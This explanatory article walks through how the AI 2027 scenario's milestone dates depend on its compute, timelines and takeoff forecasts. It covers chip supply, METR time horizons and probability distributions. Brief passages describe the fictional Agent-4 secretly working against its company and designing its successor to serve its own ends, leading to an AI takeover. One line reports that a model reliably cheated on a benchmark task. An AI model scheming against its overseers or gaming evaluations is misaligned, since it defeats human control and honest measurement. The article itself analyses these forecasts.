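# How the AI 2027 scenario is tied to its compute, timelines and takeoff forecasts

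## What is AI 2027, and which forecasts were published with it?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about the near future of artificial intelligence. It opens in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants that can order a burrito. By December 2027 it has reached artificial superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. The authors published it online on 3 April 2025 as a forecast, with the stated goal of predictive accuracy, and warned readers not to take it as a recommendation. They also published five research supplements with it, which contain the arguments for claims that the story makes without much defence.

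The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. In August 2021 he wrote an earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, in which he predicted chain-of-thought reasoning and sweeping export controls on AI chips. Eli Lifland is a competitive forecaster who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean was finishing two computer science degrees at Harvard. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the group's material to make it readable. The group wrote the scenario one period at a time, starting from the present, then discarded that draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

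### The story and its dates

The scenario follows OpenBrain, a company the authors invented to avoid singling out a real one. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. The leading Chinese company, also fictional, is DeepCent. OpenBrain plans to build AIs that are good at AI research and use each one to build the next. Agent-0 is its public model in late 2025. Agent-1 helps its researchers from early 2026. In January 2027, Agent-2 is nearly as good as the top human experts at designing and running experiments, but still mediocre at deciding which ones are worth running.

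AI 2027 uses a number called the AI R&D progress multiplier to track how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than with human researchers alone. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, so OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI help.

The multiplier accounts for everything that takes time in research, including waiting for experiments to finish, so an AI that writes code a hundred times faster than a person gives a multiplier far below 100. It also covers only progress in algorithms. The authors estimate that better algorithms supply about half of AI progress and more computing power supplies the other half, which AI help doesn't speed up. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

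A high multiplier also cannot last. In the book version of the scenario, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) imagine that the cost of training a model like GPT-4 halves every year when humans do the research. With a multiplier of 100, it would halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times, because the AIs would soon reach the limits that human researchers would have reached in five to ten years.

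The first of the story's four dated milestones comes in March 2027, when OpenBrain builds Agent-3, a *superhuman coder* (SC). *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines an SC as an AI that the company can run, using 5% of its computing budget, in 30 times as many copies as it has human researchers, with each copy finishing the coding tasks of AI research 30 times faster than the company's top coder. Coding here means implementing experiments, not choosing them. In the story, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, a workforce equal to 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times normal speed, but the multiplier rises only to 4 because coding was just one of the things slowing research.

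A *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) meets the same standard of speed and numbers for the whole of AI research, including the choice of experiments. The authors date it to August 2027. (There is a small wobble here, since Agent-4, which they introduce as the superhuman AI researcher, turns up in the chapter for September.)

The *superintelligent AI researcher* (SIAR), an AI vastly better at AI research than the best human, arrives in November. Kokotajlo and Lifland require its lead over the company's best researcher to be twice that researcher's lead over the median one, on a logarithmic scale. If the best researcher's work is worth ten times the median researcher's, an SIAR's work is worth a hundred times the best researcher's. The definition is imprecise, because they also describe the requirement as two doublings more than the human gap, which would make it forty times. *Artificial superintelligence*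 (ASI), which arrives in December, has roughly the same lead in every cognitive task, measured against the best and median professionals in each field.

| Date in the story | Leading model | Progress multiplier | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | |
| January 2027 | Agent-1, latest version | 2 | |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4 | SC |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | |
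| August 2027 | Agent-3, with Agent-4 on the way | 25 | SAR |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | |
| November 2027 | Agent-5 | none in the narrative | SIAR |
| December 2027 | Agent-5 | none in the narrative | ASI |

The last two rows belong to one of two endings. In September, OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and in October someone leaks their memo to the press. A committee of company and government representatives must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

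In the racing ending, the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's own ends, December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could have kept control, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, whose multiplier has reached 70, and falls back on Safer-1, a more transparent model with a multiplier of 20. Safer-3 reaches a multiplier of 200 in February 2028, and Safer-4 reaches superintelligence in April, so the slowdown delays superintelligence by about four months.

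The authors are less confident in the dates from 2027 on. For 2025 and 2026, they mostly extended straight-line trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 on, AI speeds up AI research in the scenario, so the trends are no longer straight lines. The authors thought the year's progress, from an AI that can mostly do a research engineer's job to one that beats all humans at everything, could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster, taking anywhere from under three months to five years. The AI Futures Project later explained in a note that 2027 was the authors' single most likely year and was earlier than their medians.

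### Five supplements, three of them in a chain

Alexander thought that many readers had missed the supplements altogether. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027* he credited them with turning the scenario "from cool story to research-backed debate contribution". Each of them takes up one question:

- Compute forecast: how much computing power will the leading AI companies have through 2027, and how many copies of their models can they run on it?
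- Timelines forecast: when will a company first have a superhuman coder?
- Takeoff forecast: how long will it take to get from the superhuman coder to superintelligence?
- AI goals forecast: what goals will such AIs end up with, and will they be the ones their developers intended?
- Security forecast: how likely are spies to steal the models and the secrets behind them?

The goals forecast helps explain why Agent-4 turns against its makers, and the security forecast helps explain how China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. The scenario's milestone dates depend on the compute, timelines and takeoff forecasts, which build on one another.

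According to the AI Futures Project's *Research* page, the compute forecast supports the story's claims that companies will train AIs with 1,000 times the computing power used to train GPT-4, and that by 2027 they will have hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants working internally. The second claim is built into the definition of the superhuman coder, which requires a company to have enough chips to run many copies of the model, however good the model is.

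The timelines forecast then estimates when the SC will arrive, using the *time horizon* as its main evidence. An AI has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a skilled human an hour. The evaluation group METR found that the time horizon for coding tasks doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024, and every four months from 2024 onward. In the story, the trend keeps speeding up, and by March 2027 AIs can complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that would take a skilled human years. The forecast combines the time horizon trend with estimates of the gap between METR's tidy tasks and real work.

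The takeoff forecast starts where the timelines forecast stops, at the arrival of the superhuman coder (SC). Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that the SC arrives in March 2027, because that is when it arrives in the story, rather than using the full range of possible dates. All their later dates are therefore conditional on that one. If the SC came a year late, everything after it would move by at least a year, and probably by more, since they note that a later SC would also lengthen the steps that follow. Slow progress up to that point would suggest that the rest is hard too.

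Kokotajlo and Lifland also assume that training compute doesn't grow during the takeoff, so all the acceleration after the SC has to come from better software. AIs can improve software and put it to use almost at once, whereas new chips take a long time to design and manufacture. The compute forecast therefore matters more for reaching the SC than for their calculations of what happens afterwards.

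### How to read the numbers

The timelines and takeoff forecasts give *probability distributions*, which spread probability over many possible answers instead of picking a single date. For the step from SC to SAR, for example, Kokotajlo and Lifland begin with the *human-only time*, which is how long the step would take human researchers with no AI help and a fixed stock of hardware. They give a 15% chance that this time is zero, because the first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman researcher. For the remaining 85%, they use a lognormal distribution with a median of 4 years and an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years.

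The *median* is 4 years, so the true figure is as likely to be below 4 years as above. The *80% interval* runs from 1.5 to 10 years, with a 10% chance that the true figure is lower and a 10% chance that it is higher.

*Lognormal* means that the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, so the forecaster is thinking in ratios. The median here is 4 years. Ten years is 2.5 times the median, and the median is about 2.7 times 1.5 years, so the two ends of the range are about equally far from the median as ratios, although 10 is further away in years. A lognormal distribution never goes below zero and has a long right tail. This suits research problems, which can't take negative time and sometimes take far longer than hoped.

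Because the distribution has a long tail, its mode, median and mean differ. The *mode*, or single most likely value, is roughly 2.3 years, while the median is four years and the mean is a little over five. A forecaster can therefore say "most likely a bit over two years" and "even odds by four years" without contradicting herself. The same is true of arrival dates. The copy of *AI 2027* on the Effective Altruism Forum reports that one version of its model had a median of 2028 for the superhuman coder and a most likely year of 2027.

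Human-only time is longer than calendar time, because the researchers in the story have AI help. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the progress multiplier at 5 for an SC (slightly above the story's 4) and at 25 for an SAR. If the step would take humans 4 years on their own, it would take almost ten months at a steady multiplier of 5 and about two months at a steady 25. In their model the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 during the step, so the time needed is somewhere between the two.

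But 4 years was only one possible human-only time, so the computer runs a *simulation*. In each run, it draws a human-only time at random from the distribution and works out the calendar time. One run might start with 4 years, the next with 1.7 or 12, and about one in seven with zero. After many runs, the middle result is the median forecast, and cutting off the lowest and highest tenths leaves the 80% interval.

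The median estimate for this step was 0.3 years, with a 10% chance of it taking more than 0.95 years. Adding 0.3 years to March 2027 gives July, a month before the SAR appears in the story.

The same procedure extends to the later milestones, and the uncertainty grows with each one. For ASI, the median is April 2028, and the 80% interval runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. The story's date of December 2027 is well inside that interval and four months before the median. However, the takeoff forecast's entry on the AI Futures Project's research page describes *AI 2027* as predicting superintelligence in 2028.

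## How does the compute forecast set what the company in the story can do?

OpenBrain needs computing power to train each new Agent and then to run enough copies of it to do the company's research. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) estimated how much the company would have for each purpose. Dean started with the world's supply of AI chips, worked out one leading company's share, and divided that share among the company's activities.

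The unit throughout is the *H100-equivalent* (H100e), which is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024. A chip that does 2.5 times as many operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.5 H100e.

### From chip factories to one company

The world's supply grows because each square centimetre of chip does more computing every year, and because factories make more chips.

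Dean estimated how fast chips improve by comparing the H100 with Rubin, which Nvidia planned for wide use in 2027. Rubin does about six times as many operations a second but is about 2.4 times as large, so it does 2.5 times as many for the same area of silicon. Over three years, that is an improvement of 1.35 times a year, the same as the historical trend.

The forecast has the number of AI chips growing 1.65 times a year. Dean doubted that silicon wafers would run short, because in 2023 AI chips took up at most 3% of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. The tighter limits were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the process that joins a processor to its memory. Dean expected capacity for both to double each year, but lowered the growth in chips from 2 to 1.65 times a year because newer designs are harder to manufacture. Venkat Somala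 later confirmed in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* that packaging and memory were the limits on AI chip production in 2025.

Multiplying 1.35 by 1.65 gives a little over 2.2, and Dean uses 2.25. At about that rate, factories produce 11 million H100e in 2025, 25 million in 2026 and 60 million in 2027. If chips last about four years, the world's stock grows from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 18 million at year-end, 40 million a year later and 100 million at the end of 2027.

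The leading company's share of that stock also rises. Dean modeled the leader on OpenAI and estimated that OpenAI was renting about 460,000 H100s at the end of 2024, or 5% of the world's total. By the end of 2027 the leader uses 20%, because its revenue gives its investors a reason to build for it, while smaller customers get crowded out. With ten times as many chips in the world and four times the share, the company has 40 times as much compute, which means its compute grows by a factor of about 3.4 each year.

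Growth like that is hard to keep up for long. A company with 20% of the world's chips can increase its share at most fivefold, and Dean expected wafers to become a constraint after 2027, slowing the growth in chip production from 1.65 times a year to about 1.25. So a delay of a few years would change more than the scenario's dates, because the company's compute would be growing more slowly by then.

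### What it takes to train Agent-2

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into the model. Dean derived one for each Agent in the story:

| Model | Training period | World stock (H100e) | Company's share | Part of that spent on training | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-0 | October 2024 – May 2025 | 10M | 6% | 40% | 10²⁷ |
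| Agent-1 | July 2025 – February 2026 | 18M | 9% | 40% | 4 × 10²⁷ |
| Agent-2 | April 2026 – March 2027 | 38M | 14% | 36% | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| Agent-3 | March – August 2027 | 60M | 16% | 24% | a further 10²⁸ |
| Agent-4 | August – December 2027 | 80M | 18% | 20% | a further 10²⁸ |

Agent-2's training compute can be calculated from the forecast's chip numbers. While Agent-2 trains, the world has 38 million H100e on average. The company uses 14% of them, or 5.3 million, and puts 36% of its share, or 1.9 million, into training. An H100 can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but chips are often idle until data arrives, so Dean assumes that they reach 30% of that. Training lasts eleven months, or about 29 million seconds. Multiplying 1.9 million chips by 10¹⁵ operations a second, 0.3 and 29 million seconds gives 1.7 × 10²⁸ operations, which rounds to the 2 × 10²⁸ in the table. GPT-4 took about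 2 × 10²⁵, so Agent-2 is the model with 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute.

Training runs stop getting bigger after Agent-2. Dean expects no large *pre-training* runs, where a new model learns from scratch by predicting text, in 2027. Instead, the company keeps improving its big 2026 model through *post-training*, mostly by having it practise tasks and rewarding success. The thousandfold increase has therefore ended by the time the superhuman coder arrives, which fits the takeoff forecast's assumption that training compute stays fixed from then on.

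The training dates fit the story less neatly. Agent-2 is at work in January 2027, two months before its training run ends, which makes sense if the company uses early versions while training continues, as Dean expects. But Agent-3's run only begins in March 2027, the same month it appears in the story as a superhuman coder, so by these dates nearly all the training behind the superhuman coder is Agent-2's.

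### From 6% of the chips to 300,000 researchers

In 2027 the company spends 6% of its compute on running AIs that do its research. In the first quarter it has 7 million H100 equivalents, so about 400,000 of them run the AI researchers. The number of AI researchers they can run depends on the size of the model and on computer memory.

Dean puts the model's size at 10 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make it up. This comes from multiplying GPT-4o's estimated 200 billion parameters by the square root of 1,000, since parameters usually grow more slowly than training compute. The result is 6.3 trillion, so 10 trillion is a generous rounding.

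A language model writes one token (roughly a word) at a time. For every token, the chip must read the model's parameters from memory, plus a stored record of the text each copy is working on. The speed of this reading, called *memory bandwidth*, usually limits how fast the model can write. Dean imagines that by 2027 the company has designed its own chip for this purpose, with the processing power of 100 H100s, the bandwidth of 200, and 17.8 terabytes of memory. The 400,000 H100e equal 4,000 of these chips in processing power.

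One such chip can hold the whole model, which takes 5 terabytes at 4 bits per parameter. Dean sets aside 1.8 terabytes for other uses and leaves 11 for the copies' records. A record of 20,000 tokens needs about 25 gigabytes, so the chip has room for 440 copies. At each step, the chip reads the parameters once for all the copies, plus their records, for a total of 16 terabytes. At 720 terabytes a second, it can do this 45 times a second. A thousand chips would run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each.

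The company could also run far fewer copies, each much faster. If it spreads the model over ten chips and serves only ten copies from them, it has ten times the bandwidth and much less data to read, so each copy writes 1,350 tokens a second. A thousand chips would then run 1,000 copies.

Dean assumes that the company settles in the middle, with 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second in early 2027. One way to get exactly these numbers is to put the 4,000 chips in groups of four, with 300 copies to a group. Each group reads 12.5 terabytes per step at 2,880 terabytes a second, so it completes 230 steps a second. Dean equates human thinking with about ten words a second, so these copies think a little over 20 times as fast as a person.

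| Quarter of 2027 | Compute for AI researchers (H100e) | Copies | Tokens per second | Model size (parameters) | Progress multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 400,000 | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion | 4 |
| Second | 600,000 | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion | 10 |
| Third | 800,000 | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion | 50 |
| Fourth (racing ending) | 1 million | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion | 2,000 |

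This is far more than the definition of a superhuman coder requires. At 30 copies per human researcher, a company with 1,000 researchers needs 30,000 copies, a tenth of what OpenBrain could run. The definition also requires 30-fold speed on coding tasks, which isn't quite the same as writing speed, but a company that needs so few copies can run each one much faster. OpenBrain therefore has enough chips to run a superhuman coder in March 2027. Whether it has one by then depends on whether 2 × 10²⁸ operations of training can produce a good enough model, and the compute forecast gives no argument about that.

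In the story, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3 in March 2027, while Dean's forecast gives 300,000 for that quarter. The difference may come only from how the same chips are divided among copies. With 200 copies on each group of four chips, each copy would write about 290 tokens a second, which is close to the 30 times human speed given in the story. Dean doesn't draw this connection.

The figures for the end of 2027 are harder to reconcile. The table has 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second. In the summary of the same forecast, Dean expects about a million copies at 500 words a second, on the same 6% of compute. Trading copies for speed can't explain the difference, because both numbers are higher in the summary. Dean doesn't explain it, but part of the reason might be that the table shows averages for the quarter and the company is still adding chips in December.

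### Where the story feeds back into the forecast

The multipliers in the last column of that table, including the 2,000-fold speedup of AI research, come from the capabilities side of the project, not from anything about chips. Several of the compute figures depend on them.

Dean writes that the estimates of how many chips the world makes and who gets them are "relatively informed and independent of the AI 2027 scenario". The estimates of how the company uses its chips, how many AI researchers it runs, and what it earns and spends are "far more conditional" on AI capabilities improving as fast as they do in the story.

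Research experiments take 4% of the company's compute in 2024, 14% in early 2027 and 35% by the end of that year. Their share grows because the company comes to have hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, who have more ideas than it has the chips to test. Dean holds the AI researchers themselves at 6% because running more of them would leave less compute for their experiments. The share for serving customers drops from 33% to 13%, partly because the company delays releasing its best models and uses them for its own research. The company would have little reason to make these changes if the superhuman coder didn't arrive in 2027.

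The decrease in model size depends on the story even more directly. The company's best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027, while its ability rises from that of a median human researcher to far beyond any human. Dean attributes this to AI researchers discovering much more efficient algorithms, and argues that it is physically possible because the human brain may be equivalent to a model of only about 1 trillion parameters. If the models stayed at 10 trillion, the same groups of four chips would run 600,000 copies at about 260 tokens a second instead of 430. That would still be a huge workforce, so the growth in chips accounts for most of its size. But the superintelligence of these researchers is an assumption taken from the story.

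The revenue forecast also depends on what AI can do. The leading company's revenue is $4 billion in 2024, $14 billion in 2025, $45 billion in 2026 and $140 billion in 2027, when its compute costs $100 billion. Dean got these figures by extending OpenAI's early growth and letting it slow gradually, but customers in 2027 are paying for AI that can replace a remote worker, so AI must be able to do that by then. The forecasting company FutureSearch reached a similar figure of $100 billion by mid-2027. It observed that the fastest-growing companies have been going from $1 billion to $100 billion in less and less time, and that doing so in four years would be a record but in line with the trend.

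The revenue helps to pay for the chips, so even the "independent" estimates depend partly on the scenario. Dean also assumes that AI helps to design chips in 2027, which raises their average efficiency to 2.4 times the H100's, instead of the 2.2 that the trend alone would give. Without this small effect, the world would have about 95 million H100e at the end of 2027 rather than 100 million.

The same goes for electricity, where the totals mostly follow from the number of chips. By December 2027 the leading company draws about 10 gigawatts, or 0.8% of US generating capacity, and AI worldwide draws 60 gigawatts.

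### The chips that companies have now

The estimates that depend least on the story have held up well. Dean projected a world stock of 18 million H100e at the end of 2025. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running. Epoch AI counts operations slightly differently, but it explains in *AI Chip Sales* that the choice of measure rarely matters much. The stock roughly tripled during 2025, while Dean projected that it would double from a higher starting point. For the end of 2026, Dean projected 40 million. Epoch AI expected the stock to grow two- to threefold that year, which would bring total sales to between 40 and 60 million. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the capacity added each quarter had been growing about 2.5 times a year since 2024,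 slightly faster than Dean's 2.25.

The leading company's compute is also on schedule. Dean forecast that the leader would have 9% of 18 million H100e, or 1.6 million, in the months around the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had about 1.74 million that December, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Dean forecast that the leader would average 4 million in 2026 and 7 million in the first quarter of 2027. Epoch AI expected OpenAI's compute to roughly quadruple again in 2026, which would also take it to about 7 million. Revenue and compute spending are, if anything, slightly ahead of the forecast. Dean expected the leader to be earning $50 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Anthropic was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year by May. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, while Dean forecast $40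 billion.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project judged compute growth to be mostly on pace with its own scenario, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Its best guess was that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, though it was very unsure because companies disclose so little. Epoch AI put the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, which is about half the training compute of the scenario's Agent-0 and an eighth of that of Agent-1, which was due to finish training in February 2026.

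The missing compute may have gone into experiments. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 most of OpenAI's research and development compute went to research and experiments, and only a minority to final training runs. Dean estimated that 40% of all the company's compute went to training runs that year and 4% to experiments. The categories don't match exactly, since Dean's figure for training runs includes attempts at a next-generation model that might never ship. Still, if Epoch AI is right, a company with all of OpenBrain's chips could enter 2027 with a much smaller model than Agent-2 and less room to expand its experiments than the forecast assumes.

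## How did the timelines forecast arrive at a superhuman coder around 2027?

A company must train a superhuman coder (SC) before it can use its chips to run one. In *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) estimated when a leading company would first have an SC. Nikola Jurkovic was at Harvard and was a part-time intern at METR, the group that measures time horizons.

The Timelines Forecast uses two methods. The first extends METR's time horizon trend until it reaches the length of tasks a superhuman coder would have to handle. The second starts from the date when AIs match the best humans on a benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds the time they would need to progress from there to real work inside a company. Forecasters from FutureSearch used the second method with their own numbers.

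In both methods, the forecasters assumed no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supply chains. Each forecaster then gave a separate all-things-considered forecast that allows for these events.

### The starting point and the doubling time

The trend comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They collected 170 software and research tasks, which took skilled people anywhere from a second to about 30 hours. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task was to make a program for testing stock trades run 30 times faster. Each AI tried each task about eight times. The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve to its results:

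P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, with σ(0) equal to one half. If a task takes a human time *h*, the AI has a 50% chance of completing it, so *h* is the AI's 50% time horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

The best AI METR tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes but an 80% horizon of only about 15 minutes. Lifland and Jurkovic started their forecast from the 15-minute figure. They reasoned that an AI with skills as even as a person's could match human programmers with a success rate somewhat below 50%. Current AIs are much less even and might need 90% or more. They expected a superhuman coder to be somewhere in between and settled on 80%, partly because METR already reported 80% horizons.

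The 15-minute starting point is uncertain. METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would raise the 80% horizons of recent AIs by up to 100%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a reanalysis, found that the time a task takes humans is a good guide overall to how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes, the range that includes the starting point. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. But the effect on the forecast is small. If the true starting point were 2.3 times higher, the AIs would need 1.2 fewer doublings, and the forecast date would be about five months earlier.

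The time per doubling matters more, because any error in it gets multiplied by the number of doublings. Lifland and Jurkovic had three figures to choose from:

- seven months, for METR's tasks from 2019 to 2025
- three and a half months, for METR's tasks from 2024 onward
- two and a half months, for another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, from late 2023

The forecasters judged that the doubling time was about 4.5 months, with an 80% interval of 2.5 to 9 months. The two faster figures were the weaker evidence. The figure for 2024 onward was based on only a few AIs, and it rose from 104 days to 143 in a revised version of the METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). Kwa and colleagues also thought the SWE-bench figure was too fast, because its estimates of how long humans take were too low for the easiest tasks.

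Still, the guess has held up. METR (2026) remeasured the trend in January 2026 with more long tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days (4.3 months) since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November update found a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

### How long a task must a superhuman coder handle?

Nobody had data on this, and the two forecasters disagreed by a factor of about 80.

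Jurkovic estimated that a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of 1.5 months of human work, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to two years. These figures are in working time, so a month is about 160 hours and a year is 2,000. The people METR hired as a comparison had a time horizon of about 90 minutes by METR's measure, so an AI might outdo humans at many coding tasks long before its horizon reached months. Jurkovic thought an AI with a one-month horizon could probably automate large parts of AI research, with a little help from colleagues.

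Lifland reached ten years in two steps. He first asked how long a task an SC would have to complete in a real job, if the best engineers did the timing, and answered six months. He then raised this to ten years because METR's tasks are easier than they look:

- They come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real projects mostly lack.
- METR timed competent people, but not the best ones.
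- Those people were new to the code. On a handful of real problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

Lifland's 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years. He admitted 1,200 years sounds high, but thought the gap between METR's tasks and real work might be very big. In August 2026, he said in the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that people "disagree wildly" about the capability needed. He counted this as one of the method's two big limitations, along with the shape of the curve.

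### Ten doublings or sixteen

Jurkovic's 1.5 months is about 250 hours, or 1,000 times the starting point of 15 minutes, so the horizon has to double about ten times (2^10 = 1,024). Lifland's ten years is 20,000 hours, or 80,000 times the starting point, which takes a little over 16 doublings.

If each doubling takes 4.5 months, ten doublings take 45 months and sixteen take 72. Counting from March 2025, that puts Jurkovic's threshold in December 2028 and Lifland's in March 2031.

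But Lifland gave only a 45% chance to a constant doubling time, and Jurkovic 50%. Lifland put another 45%, and Jurkovic 40%, on *superexponential* growth, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first doubling then takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third 3.65, and the sixteenth less than one. The total for *n* doublings is a geometric sum:

4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … + 4.5 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

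For ten doublings, 0.9¹⁰ is 0.349, so the total is 45 × 0.651, or 29 months. For sixteen, 0.9¹⁶ is 0.185, so the total is 37 months. Both forecasters gave the remaining 10% probability to slowing growth, with each doubling taking 10% longer than the last.

| Growth of the time horizon | Ten doublings (Jurkovic) | Sixteen doublings (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 months: August 2027 | 37 months: April 2028 |
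| Constant 4.5 months | 45 months: December 2028 | 72 months: March 2031 |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 72 months: March 2031 | 162 months: September 2038 |

For Lifland's threshold, moving from constant to superexponential growth brings the date forward by three years. It also makes the choice of threshold matter much less. The two forecasters' thresholds give dates 27 months apart with a constant doubling time, but only seven months apart on the superexponential curve, because each doubling is faster than the last. The total time on that curve can't exceed 45 months, however many doublings a superhuman coder requires, and critics later attacked this property.

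So the forecast depends heavily on the case for superexponential growth. Lifland and Jurkovic had some data to support it, since the horizon had been doubling faster from 2024 onward than over the whole period. But METR reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a plain exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve, which is one kind of superexponential growth.

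The main argument was that each doubling of a project's length requires fewer new skills. Someone who can complete a one-month project already knows how to plan, notice mistakes and change course, so a two-month project requires little that is new. Going from a one-day project to a two-day project seems a bigger step. Lifland and Jurkovic weren't sure that this applied to AIs, which had so far relied more on knowledge than on general reasoning.

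Lifland also argues that the horizon must become infinite one day, which steady exponential growth could never achieve. His reasoning is that no task is too long for an AI that is better than the best human at tasks of every length. But Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledge in a footnote to the forecast that METR's measure counts how often the AI succeeds, not whether it beats a human. An AI that outdid every human at long tasks might still fail most of them, and its measured horizon would then be finite. They add that even if the horizon does eventually become infinite, it's unclear how much this tells us about growth in the range they were forecasting.

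Lifland told AXRP that he thought growth should probably be superexponential, but he didn't know of much empirical support and saw that others disagreed. He therefore gave superexponential growth a 45% weight, similar to the weight he gave exponential growth.

Newer measurements don't yet show whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking. Faisal reports that the best AIs of November 2026 can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. If this is a 50% horizon, like METR's headline figures, it is closer to the superexponential curve than to a constant doubling time of 4.5 months. Starting from 59 minutes in March 2025, the superexponential curve would have reached about 47 hours by then, compared with about 21 hours at the constant rate. But a constant doubling time of 3.6 months would have reached 46 hours, so the data fit both. The two soon diverge, because at a constant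 3.6 months Lifland's threshold arrives around the end of 2029 instead of April 2028.

The first method ends with two small adjustments. Lifland and Jurkovic added four months, with an 80% interval of 0.5 to 30 months, for AIs to reach the speed and low cost an SC needs. They had estimated about seven months for this step starting from human cost and speed, but the AIs in METR's tests were already about five times faster than people and perhaps five to ten times cheaper. They then subtracted 1.2 months because METR tests public AIs, and companies may have better ones they haven't released.

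With both adjustments, even the earliest date in the table moves from August to November 2027, eight months after the superhuman coder appears in the story. Any earlier date has to depend on other factors, mainly the help that AIs give to research before then.

### From a benchmark to a real job

Lifland gave the second method considerably more weight. The first accounts for the messiness of real work only by requiring a very long time horizon, while the second estimates each missing ability separately.

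The timelines forecast starts with RE-Bench, a METR benchmark of seven research tasks such as speeding up a piece of low-level code or fine-tuning a small language model. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of them, dropping one because AIs could do well on it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. The typical human expert scored 0.12 after two hours of work and 0.66 after eight. Claude scored about 0.6 when it could make many attempts and keep the best.

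The Timelines Forecast counted the benchmark as *saturated* when an AI scored 1.5 at no more than human cost. About 95% of the human attempts fell below that score, which the forecast took to be roughly the best human's average. To predict when saturation would happen, it fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores so far. Nobody knows the highest possible score, so the forecast drew it from a bell curve centred on 2. The fit gave a saturation date in 2026.

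The forecasters then used their judgement to widen this range. Jurkovic's 80% interval ran from August 2025 to November 2026, while Lifland and FutureSearch shared a much wider one, from September 2025 to January 2031. If these lognormal distributions start in April 2025, Jurkovic's median is around the end of 2025 and Lifland's is October 2026.

An AI at that level could do well-defined research tasks of about eight hours, but would need a lot of supervision on real work. Lifland and Jurkovic listed seven gaps between it and a superhuman coder, and ordered them so that each milestone includes all the earlier ones. They measured each gap in months of progress at the 2024 pace. The table gives the forecasters' medians.

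| What the AI still has to achieve | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks of up to about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 | METR's trend, adjusted by judgement |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 | Rough trend in lines of code |
| Work without tests or scores | 6 | 3 | 18.3 | Mostly judgement |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 | Judgement |
| A company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 | Judgement |
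| The speed and low cost of an SC | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 | Trends in prices |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 | Judgement |
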